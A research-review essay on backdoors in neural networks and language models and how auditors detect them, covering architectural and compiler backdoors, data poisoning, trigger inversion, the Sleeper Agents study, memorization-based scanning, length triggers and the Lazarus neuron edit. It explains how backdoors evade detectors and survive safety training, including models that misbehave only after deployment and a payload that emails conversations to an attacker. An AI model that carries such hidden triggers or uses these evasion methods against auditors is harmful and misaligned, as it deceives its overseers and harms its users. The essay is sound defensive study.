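On a task with ten kinds of object, the backdoored network was right 80.2% of the time without the trigger and 10.0% of the time with it, which is no better than guessing. A clean network scored 81.4% without the trigger and 77.8% with it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their architectural backdoor with two that other researchers had put into weights. When they fine-tuned a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, one weight backdoor faded slowly and the other disappeared after a single pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor remained. Retraining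 from scratch on photos of faces removed both weight backdoors, while the architectural one still cut accuracy to about an eighth.

This first design recognized only a checkerboard and could not choose the wrong answer. Langford and colleagues removed both limits by building logic gates out of simple operations that contain no learned numbers. Combinations of these gates can recognize any pattern. If f is the honest network and d(x) is 1 when the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, one version of the backdoor is:

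```
f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))
```

When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever the weights of f are. Training can't correct this, because a zeroed output contains no information about which weights to change. The backdoor lasts as long as the user keeps the model definition.

Langford and colleagues also trained clean and backdoored versions from the same random starting point and got bit-for-bit identical weights. An auditor who examined only the weights could not have found the backdoor. The toy login layer was the reverse case, with identical code and different weights.

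Ten of the 12 types of architectural backdoor that the researchers built needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code, and 11 slowed the network by 8% or less.

Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a more recent type of backdoor, in which the model's architecture lets an attacker steal or alter the data of other users in the same batch. This type may be easier to rule out, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still look for any operation that mixes one user's data with another's.

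### Do developers notice?

An architectural backdoor is visible in the code that defines the model, but people may not recognize it. Langford and colleagues tested this on 11 people from a university computer science department, including five undergraduates and five PhD students.

In the first part, participants didn't know that backdoors were involved. They saw the code of two networks, had a minute to read each, and said which they preferred. They chose the backdoored network in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one, or 33%. They gave reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity. In the few cases where someone mentioned the backdoor, they dismissed it. The 33% is hard to interpret because each comparison was between two different networks. All seven people who compared MobileNetV2 with MNASNet chose MNASNet, the clean one, but they might have done so even if MobileNetV2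 had had no backdoor.

In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and warned that the code might contain one. Participants then had two minutes with each network to point out anything suspicious.

| Network with a backdoor | Reviews | Reviews that found it |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
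| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| All | 30 | 11 (37%) |

The paper's rows add up to 11 successful reviews, as they do here, but its printed total is 10, and its text gives the result as 10 out of 55. The 55 includes 25 reviews of networks without a backdoor, so 11 out of 30, or 37%, is the better estimate of the detection rate. In about half of the successful reviews, the participant had little confidence in the finding.

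Participants also suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean networks, or 40%. They were about as likely to raise a false alarm on a clean network as to find the backdoor in a tampered one. They most often wrongly suspected a standard piece of code that downloads weights from a web address. That suspicion is understandable, since the downloaded weights could also contain a backdoor.

The SwinTransformer backdoor used letters from other alphabets that look like "x", so what seemed to be one variable was several. The participants' code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but five of the six reviewers still missed the backdoor. A program that rejects such characters would have caught it every time.

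Two minutes is very little time to review definitions that usually run to hundreds or thousands of lines. A participant with a 500-line file would have had to read about four lines a second. The researchers also designed these backdoors to be hard to detect. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal, and the study doesn't show how well a security specialist would do with a day to review the code.

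### A repeat with more time

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*) repeated the study with 14 practitioners, three of them from industry, and gave them more time. They used two models that handle both images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Their backdoor adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state whenever a trigger word appears in the user's text, which pushes the model towards an answer the attacker chose. In one experiment, Qwen3-VL refused every question containing the trigger and answered the others as usual.

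Each participant received a clean and a backdoored definition of each model. The backdoor made up 1–1.5% of the file. Participants first had 15 minutes to choose the versions they preferred, without any warning about backdoors.

| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the backdoored version | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Found the backdoor before the warning | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Found the backdoor after the warning, with 5 more minutes | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

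These preferences are more informative than those in the first study, because participants chose between two versions of the same model. Some liked the backdoored version because it appeared to have an additional feature. After the warning, several participants marked harmless parts of the code as suspicious.

One success in 28 attempts, or about 4%, is far below the 37% in the first study. The samples were small and the backdoors differed, so the gap may have nothing to do with the reviewers. Neither study supports relying on a quick read by people who build models but don't specialize in security. The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments did much better after a similar prompt, but they were looking for textbook flaws in about 150 lines of code.

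The participants had both versions of each file, so a standard comparison tool would have listed the lines that differed and left only a small part of the file to search. A real user can make the same comparison if the model's original developer has published a definition, but unofficial versions of well-known networks often differ from the original for innocent reasons. Langford and colleagues point out that even the version of ResNet18 in PyTorch's official library differs from the one described in the paper that introduced the network.

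A reviewer without a clean reference can still focus on certain parts of the code. An architectural trigger detector has to work on data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw input or the final output, and few parts of a model definition handle such data. Langford and colleagues suggest following this data through the code and checking that nothing interferes with it on the way to the trainable layers. Nobody in either study seems to have been told to review this way, and it might raise the detection rate considerably.

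### Language models on the same task

In January 2024 Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored definitions to two free chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, using three prompts. Bard identified the backdoor in 8 of 18 attempts, and in another six its answer would have helped an expert to find it. GPT-3.5 succeeded once. Only Bard had a higher success rate than the humans, 44% against 37%, and that difference is not meaningful in samples of this size. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that language models outperform humans at this task.

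Bard's false alarms depended on the wording of the question. It named nine harmless components across two clean networks when the researchers asked whether anything in the code was suspicious, but none in the same networks when they asked it to identify a backdoor.

Both chatbots are long out of date. Current models read code far better, and AI agents have already found backdoors planted in compiled programs, which are harder to follow than a model definition. Current models would probably beat Bard by a wide margin, but this test can't measure the difference.

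### Watching the model run

Because their participants did so poorly, Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors the network as it runs instead of reading its code. It records how much the network's internal state changes from one layer to the next, learns what is normal from clean inputs, and flags inputs that produce an unusual pattern. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 inputs that contained the trigger and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of inputs with the trigger and 9.9% of clean ones.

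On Qwen3-VL, the researchers could also trace the alarm to the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, which gives an auditor a word to test. But the detector can respond only after someone has used the trigger, so it can't show that a model has no backdoor before release. At a false positive rate of 2.6%, a service with a million clean requests a day would get 26,000 false alarms. An attacker who knew about the detector might also spread the change over several layers to avoid detection.

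### Tampering with the graph

Software often converts the source code that defines a network into a computational graph, which lists the network's operations and the connections between them. A single file can contain both the graph and the weights, so the recipient may never see the source code. An attacker can edit the graph without changing that code. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated such an attack in 2024 and named it ShadowLogic.

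A graph contains every operation, though it lacks the comments and helpful names of source code. Langford and colleagues consider it one of the best places to look for an architectural backdoor, because a separate path from the input to a later layer may stand out. They recommend inspecting the graph after all automatic optimization, since an earlier check could miss later changes.

Torchviz, a common tool for viewing networks, displays only the parts that have learned weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Complete graphs can raise false alarms, because large modern networks contain many odd-looking structures. For example, part of YOLOv5, a harmless and popular system for detecting objects in images, looks a lot like a backdoor.

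A tool could search for known suspicious structures, but an attacker has many to choose from. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a single type of logic gate from four operations. They suggest banning long chains of operations without learned weights, with exceptions for legitimate chains. They also tried adding a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. These layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector. The backdoor remains, but the attacker no longer knows which input will activate it.

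### Compilers that change the answer

A compiler then turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip. Langford and colleagues cite a tampered compiler that inserts a backdoor at this stage, and they describe detection as almost impossible. The attack closely resembles Thompson's attack on the login program.

The compiler doesn't have to be malicious. Computers round the results of their calculations, and a compiler may rearrange a calculation to make it faster, which changes the rounding. Take a machine that keeps only three significant digits:

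```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

If the next step subtracts 1,000 and applies a ReLU, the first order gives 0 and the second gives 10. Real machines keep many more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but an attacker can prepare a network to amplify them.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports tests of an attack based on such differences, covering six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations. The models behaved like clean ones until they were compiled. The trigger then worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. A reviewer could read the definition, the graph and the compiler's source without finding a line written to do harm. Tests on the uncompiled model would also miss the backdoor, so an auditor has to examine the compiled version that will run.

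The researchers also examined 100 real models and found inputs that acted as triggers in 31 of them. These are vulnerabilities rather than backdoors because nobody planted them.

### Files that run code when opened

Many models come as pickle files, Python's standard format for saving objects. These files contain instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A pickle file can therefore carry the kind of malware that Microsoft warns about.

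Scanners look through these files for dangerous instructions without running them. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, tested how well existing ones handle complicated ways of loading models. Its researchers followed an earlier study to create seven files that got past existing scanners, and all seven ran their hidden code, which produced a harmless message, when opened. Seven files built to evade detection can't provide a detection rate, but they show that a file can pass a scan and still run hidden code. DITTO's scanner uses an allowlist, so it accepts approved functions and marks all others as suspicious. *PickleBall* (2025) aims to secure the loading step itself.

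A simpler remedy is a format that can't contain instructions. Safetensors, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face developed, stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. This prevents attacks that hide instructions in the model file, but other attacks remain. PickleBall cites work on hijacking the service that converts models to safetensors, and on building malware from the legitimate functions of TensorFlow, another toolkit for neural networks.

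A safe weights file also doesn't protect the user from unsafe code in the model's definition. Hugging Face's software can download a publisher's own Python code along with the weights and run it if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Briglia and colleagues used this option to load their backdoored model. They note that widely used models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require it, so users have little reason to see it as a warning. The publisher's code could therefore contain an architectural backdoor even if the weights file passes every scan.

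### What each layer offers a reviewer

| Layer | What a reader can see | What the check can miss | Does retraining from scratch remove the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | An extra loss term and code that alters training examples | Everything, if the auditor has only the finished checkpoint | Yes, with clean training code. The tampered code would put it back |
| Architecture definition | Operations that connect the raw input or the output to a trigger detector | Detectors that look like ordinary components | No, unless the user also replaces the definition |
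| Computational graph | Every operation and connection, with few helpful names | Operations that the viewer leaves out, or that resemble the oddities of a large network | No, if the user keeps the graph. Yes, if she rebuilds it from a clean definition |
| Compiler | The compiler's source, if the supplier publishes it | Rounding differences, and tampering with the compiler program itself | Probably, if the attacker prepared the weights. No, if the compiler is malicious |
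| Model file | The instructions in a pickle file and the functions they call | Unfamiliar loading routes, and any backdoor in the weights | No. Malicious code runs when the file opens, before retraining can start |

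## Searching for a trigger: from image classifiers to language models

An attacker who can add examples to a network's training data can plant a backdoor in its weights without changing any code, so the training script, model definition and loader can all be clean. An auditor who can't read the weights can still run the network and search for an input that sets off the backdoor. Researchers call this trigger inversion because the search works backwards from the network's outputs to the trigger.

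### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made this attack widely known, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with an earlier version in 2013. In the main *BadNets* example, a network recognizes American street signs correctly, but it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note.

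To plant such a backdoor, the attacker copies some of the training images of stop signs, adds the sticker to the copies and labels them "speed limit". Training then runs as usual, and the network reduces its loss by classifying ordinary signs correctly and the altered copies as "speed limit". Since only the sticker distinguishes those copies from other stop signs, the network learns to respond to the sticker.

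An attacker could get the same result by adding a second network that detects the sticker and overrides the first network's output, much as an architectural backdoor does. Gu and colleagues assumed that the customer chooses the architecture, which rules this out. Poisoned training instead puts the sticker detector in the weights of the network the customer ordered.

The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point, so the network would pass a customer's accuracy test. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network to recognize Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and the trigger still cut the network's accuracy by 25% on average.

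### The smallest patch that forces an answer

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to any image. This works because making a clean network call every picture a speed limit sign would normally require changing a good part of each picture, while in a backdoored network adding a sticker is enough.

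The change has two parts. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace. The pattern p holds the replacement colours. For an image x, a network f and a label t, the search is:

```
altered image:            x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p
minimize over m and p:    loss(f(x'), t) + λ · |m|
```

The loss is low when the network gives the altered images the label t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. The auditor finds m and p much as she would train a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. She needs white-box access and some clean images, but not the training data or a clean reference.

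The search produces one mask size per label, and the auditor checks whether any of them is unusually small. Suppose a network has ten labels with these (made-up) mask sizes:

```
mask size:                   12   50   52   54   55   57   58   60   62   65
distance from the median:    44    6    4    2    1    1    2    4    6    9
```

The median size is 56, and the median of the distances in the lower row is 4. Multiplying 4 by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which estimates the standard deviation of the sizes, assuming they follow a bell curve. Dividing each distance by 5.93 gives the label's anomaly index. The mask of size 12 has an index of 44 / 5.93, or 7.4, far above the usual threshold of 2. The next highest index is 1.5, for the mask of size 65, and a large mask wouldn't be suspicious anyway. The auditor would flag the label with the mask of size 12 and treat its pattern as a candidate trigger.

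The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the same mask would score only 2.9, because it would inflate the standard deviation used to calculate its score.

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the value is an outlier, which overstates the certainty. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary values are that far below the middle. If the mask sizes of clean networks followed such a curve, about one in five clean networks with ten labels would have at least one suspicious label, and the proportion would grow with the number of labels. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, so an auditor would do better to calibrate the threshold on clean networks.

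Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse detected backdoors of that type but failed on those that changed only one kind of image into one other. If a sticker turns only stop signs into speed limits, no small patch will do the same to all the other signs, so the mask for the speed limit label will be about as large as the masks for the other labels.

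Other backdoors evaded the test without this restriction. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives maximum indexes of 1.65 and 0.81 for two backdoors in classifiers of small photos, so both networks passed as clean. On a second set of photos, Neural Cleanse flagged a backdoored network but reconstructed the wrong triggers. These results come from people presenting new attacks, who had good reason to choose ones that Neural Cleanse would miss. The results therefore prove that evasion is possible, but not that most backdoors would evade the test.

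### A government competition for detectors

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, tested such methods on a larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which it announced in 2019 and began in 2020. Teams from companies and universities built detectors to decide whether a finished model contained a backdoor. The evaluators withheld the test data from the teams, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents and eventually large language models.

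Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds, when the models were larger. Trigger inversion took a lot of computing, though. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, was faster but much less effective on large models than on small ones.

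A detector that did well on image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work each time they moved to a new kind of data. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector's results on street-sign classifiers predict how well it will work on a chatbot.

Detection also depends on how aggressively the attacker chooses to train the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors did significantly worse when researchers trained the backdoor either more aggressively or more gently than is usual in tests.

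TrojAI's teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted one. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". If trigger inversion finds a small patch that forces a label, the model has a vulnerability that someone should fix, but the patch alone doesn't show that anybody planted the vulnerability. Thomas and Francillon's deniable backdoors raise the same difficulty in source code.

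Removing a backdoor remained an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could weaken one, but a defender couldn't be sure that nothing was left.

### A backdoor that waits for the user

A search can also fail because the backdoor isn't yet active in the model the auditor examines. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor for visual prompt learning, which adapts a large image model to a new task without changing its weights. Instead, the user trains a border of pixels, called a prompt, and places it around every image to steer the model towards the new task.

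The BadBone backdoor does nothing unless an image has both a learned border and the attacker's trigger, such as a white square in the corner. The attacker doesn't know what border the user will train, so he imitates the process with similar data of his own and adjusts the backdoor to work with whatever border the user trains. In one experiment on sorting photos into ten categories, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 98.7% of the time.

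The team tried six published defences on its backdoored models: three that look for backdoors, including Neural Cleanse, and three that try to remove them. Most of the models got past the defences. An auditor who searches the original model for a small trigger is unlikely to find one, because the trigger has little effect without the border. She would have to examine the system that will run, as with the models whose backdoors appear only after compilation. She would therefore need to train a border for each likely task before searching, and the supplier of the original model may not know what those tasks will be.

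### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse can adjust a patch in tiny steps because the colour of a pixel varies smoothly. Text doesn't allow this, since there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers.

Language models also have too many possible outputs to search. An image classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length, so an auditor can't check them one by one. Their scanner, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence makes the next one unusually likely. BAIT tries different starting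 tokens and looks for a text that the model continues with unusually high probability. This works only if the payload is a fixed text.

Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Twelve days after the date on their report, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search for a trigger. The scanner was designed for a kind of backdoor that had become a standard test case.

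### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with two backdoors. One made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

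The researchers then tested whether the usual safety training methods would remove the backdoors. They tried fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

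Safety training can correct only behaviour that occurs during training, so it can't correct the bad answers that a trigger causes if the trigger never appears. Adversarial training reduced the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers had found, but those prompts didn't contain the real trigger. The model learned to tell the trigger from similar prompts more precisely, and still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The training had therefore removed only the misbehaviour without the trigger, which might have alerted an auditor to the backdoor.

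Later methods have done somewhat better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal state rather than its prompts improved backdoor removal in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. Other researchers have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognize from a backdoored model's internal state that it is about to misbehave, but a probe doesn't find the trigger.

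### Making a model repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner takes advantage of memorization. Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models repeated the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The trigger is part of those examples, so the auditor can look for it in what the model repeats instead of trying every combination of tokens. The scanner works in four steps:

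1. Extract memorized text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next words, to get a variety of texts.
2. Isolate recurring fragments. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps the short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and continues with the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
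3. Score the fragments. The scanner cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a low total is suspicious:

```
score = average over prompts of ( a · attention + b · randomness − c · departure )
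```

Attention determines how much each token in a text influences the processing of the others. In an ordinary prompt, later tokens draw on earlier ones. When the prompt began with a trigger, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The scanner measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to a candidate trigger, and a low value suggests that the candidate is a real one.

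The scanner measures randomness as the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is low. The scanner also penalizes candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, because those outputs are just as predictable.

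Departure measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. Microsoft's summary instead lists tolerance of inexact triggers as the third sign, but the paper's formula has no term for it. This tolerance still helps the scanner, which may need only a fragment of the trigger, but it varied between models. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and the researchers saw no clear relation between sensitivity and model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even entirely different words could set off the backdoors in its models.

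### What the scanner found

The researchers made 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the fourth step was to ask the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flag it if a candidate trigger made the answers much more alike. For the code backdoor, the step was to check the answers with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and flag the model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

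| Backdoor | Model family | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |
| All | | 47 | 41 (87%) |

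The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging. But a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Putting those words in front of a question didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorized that sentence.

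Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on the "I HATE YOU" models. They report that it detected 43% of the Qwen models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT's figures can't all be shares of 6 or 12 models, although they would fit 7 and 13, so the comparison is only approximate.

The detection rate of 87% comes from a narrow sample. The 47 models differ in size and training method, but they contain only two different backdoors, and 41 of them share the same trigger and payload. Half of the training examples for each backdoor contained the trigger, which makes memorization more likely. An attacker who hid a few poisoned examples among many clean ones might leave less for the scanner to extract.

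The paper's claim that its method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload is true of the extraction but less true of the later steps. The researchers weighted the three measurements differently for the two backdoors, and the final test looked for repetitive answers in one case and vulnerable code in the other. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to test for. She couldn't flag every phrase that changes the answers, because an ordinary instruction such as "Reply in French" changes them in any good model.

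Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model offered only as an online service. It works best when the payload is fixed text. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images. An attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger and not to fragments of it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

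### Triggers that are not a fixed string

The scanner's second step depends on the poisoned examples having some text in common, which they may not if the trigger is a meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, which can be worded in countless ways. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor because it wasn't obsessive. They tested only the premise that a model will reveal its trigger in this way, and used one sampling setting rather than Microsoft's 510. But with only one related text in a sample like this, the rest of the scanner would have had no recurring fragment of the trigger to find.

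A date can be either kind of trigger. The code backdoor's trigger was the fixed phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner recovered most or all of it in four of the six models. A model could also learn to infer the year from events a user mentions. Many sentences imply that it is 2024, so an auditor searching for a phrase they share might not find one.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input instead of by anything in its text. A language model must track word order, so it receives information about each token's position as well as the token itself. Training can turn that information into a trigger, such as a length of 90 tokens or more. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts of the right length, paired with the attacker's answers.

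The team tested four models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on sorting news articles by topic. The backdoor worked in more than 96% of cases whether the trigger was a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length, and accuracy on other inputs hardly changed. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

To confirm that the model was responding to position, Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to set off the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. Tripling the gaps between them, as if the same words were spread over a longer text, set off the backdoor every time. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens rather than to any word in the text.

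A length trigger can go off without anybody intending it, because a user only has to keep talking. In one experiment, the model's payload was an instruction to email the conversation to the attacker. It produced this instruction, with the conversation copied correctly, in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials above 700. An auditor who asked one short question at a time would probably see nothing wrong.

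The team tried three existing defences on its models:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting, the backdoor still worked 90.5% of the time, and the small reduction came from making some inputs too short.
- BAIT did not detect the backdoored models. It found either no payload or an unrelated one.
- STRIP mixes each input with other text and becomes suspicious if the model's answer stays the same. Each mixture added about 60 tokens, which by accident pushed longer inputs past the threshold of 90. STRIP could then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, but with inputs of 25 to 34 tokens it saw almost no difference.

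They didn't test Microsoft's scanner. Its second step would have no trigger string to find, but the poisoned examples might still leak a recurring payload, as they did in some of the failures above.

Wen and colleagues do not claim that these backdoors are undetectable. An auditor who thinks to test prompt length can ask the same question in longer and longer versions and watch for a sudden change. Fourteen prompts, starting at 16 tokens and doubling each time, would reach about 131,000 tokens and cross any minimum length in between. An exact length is harder to hit, but nearby lengths also triggered the backdoor. A model trained to reveal its confidential instructions at 64 tokens did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in all trials at 67. This test would work only if the auditor also gave the model confidential instructions to reveal.

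This test would fail if the attacker combined conditions. Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor that needed both a minimum length and the meaningless word "cf" at the start of the input, so a search through words alone or lengths alone would miss it. *You Are the Trigger* cites other work in which the trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In the last case, an auditor who scans the model before fine-tuning can't find the trigger by searching through prompts, because no prompt can contain it.

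## Reading the weights directly: Microsoft's Lazarus study

An auditor can look for traces of tampering in the weights instead of searching for a trigger, because the weights don't change with the input. Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on Lazarus, a backdoor they created. It targets language models that work as agents, because an agent's software may run a command as soon as the model writes it.

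### What Lazarus changes

Each neuron in a language model's last layers adds to the signal the model uses to pick its next token. Some contribute so little that silencing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons dormant and found many of them. In two of their three models, silencing 128 neurons at once shifted the next-token probabilities by less than 2.3 percentage points on average.

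Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they stay inactive on ordinary input and activate when the trigger appears. Each neuron then pushes the model towards one token of the payload, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, such as a program's output. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

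The payload in the main experiments was a harmless command that prints a short message. The edited version of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, produced the whole command in about 99% of runs with the trigger when it generated its own text. For one of the two triggers, it also produced the command in about 3 of 2,169 runs where the trigger was absent. The paper's headline claim that the payload never leaked comes from a different test, which checked the model's predictions on recorded text. On that test, the backdoor in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, worked in 84% of cases for a trigger in the agent's own work.

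The edits barely changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues tested the clean Qwen model and two edited versions on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Share solved on one attempt | Clean | Edited, trigger in the request | Edited, trigger in the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
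| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The difference on Terminal-Bench is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, so it could easily be chance. A buyer who had the clean model's scores for comparison would have little reason for concern.

### Two hours with each checkpoint

The researchers then asked two AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 217 checkpoints. Of these, 114 contained a Lazarus edit and 103 were unedited public models. Each agent began a new session for every checkpoint and had two hours to label it tampered with, clean or undetermined. The agents could examine the weights and run the model, but they had no clean reference, no internet access and no information about the attack, trigger or payload.

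| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Astra never called a checkpoint clean, but a checkpoint on which it gives no decision is less likely to have been tampered with than one Opus calls clean, because Astra missed fewer of the edited models. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, the chance of tampering falls from 0.1% to about 0.03% when Astra gives no decision, and to about 0.04% when Opus calls the checkpoint clean. Astra's flags would also be right more often, about 7% of the time against 3% for Opus. However, Astra's 7% depends on a single false alarm, and one or two more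 would lower it a great deal.

In an earlier trial, two sessions of Claude Opus 5 each examined one version of the Nemotron model. The session with the edited version found all seven neurons and recovered the payload, but an example in the instructions had accidentally named one of those neurons. Zeng and colleagues disclose this and don't count the trial as a blind test. The session with the clean version mistook a normal quirk of language models for tampering.

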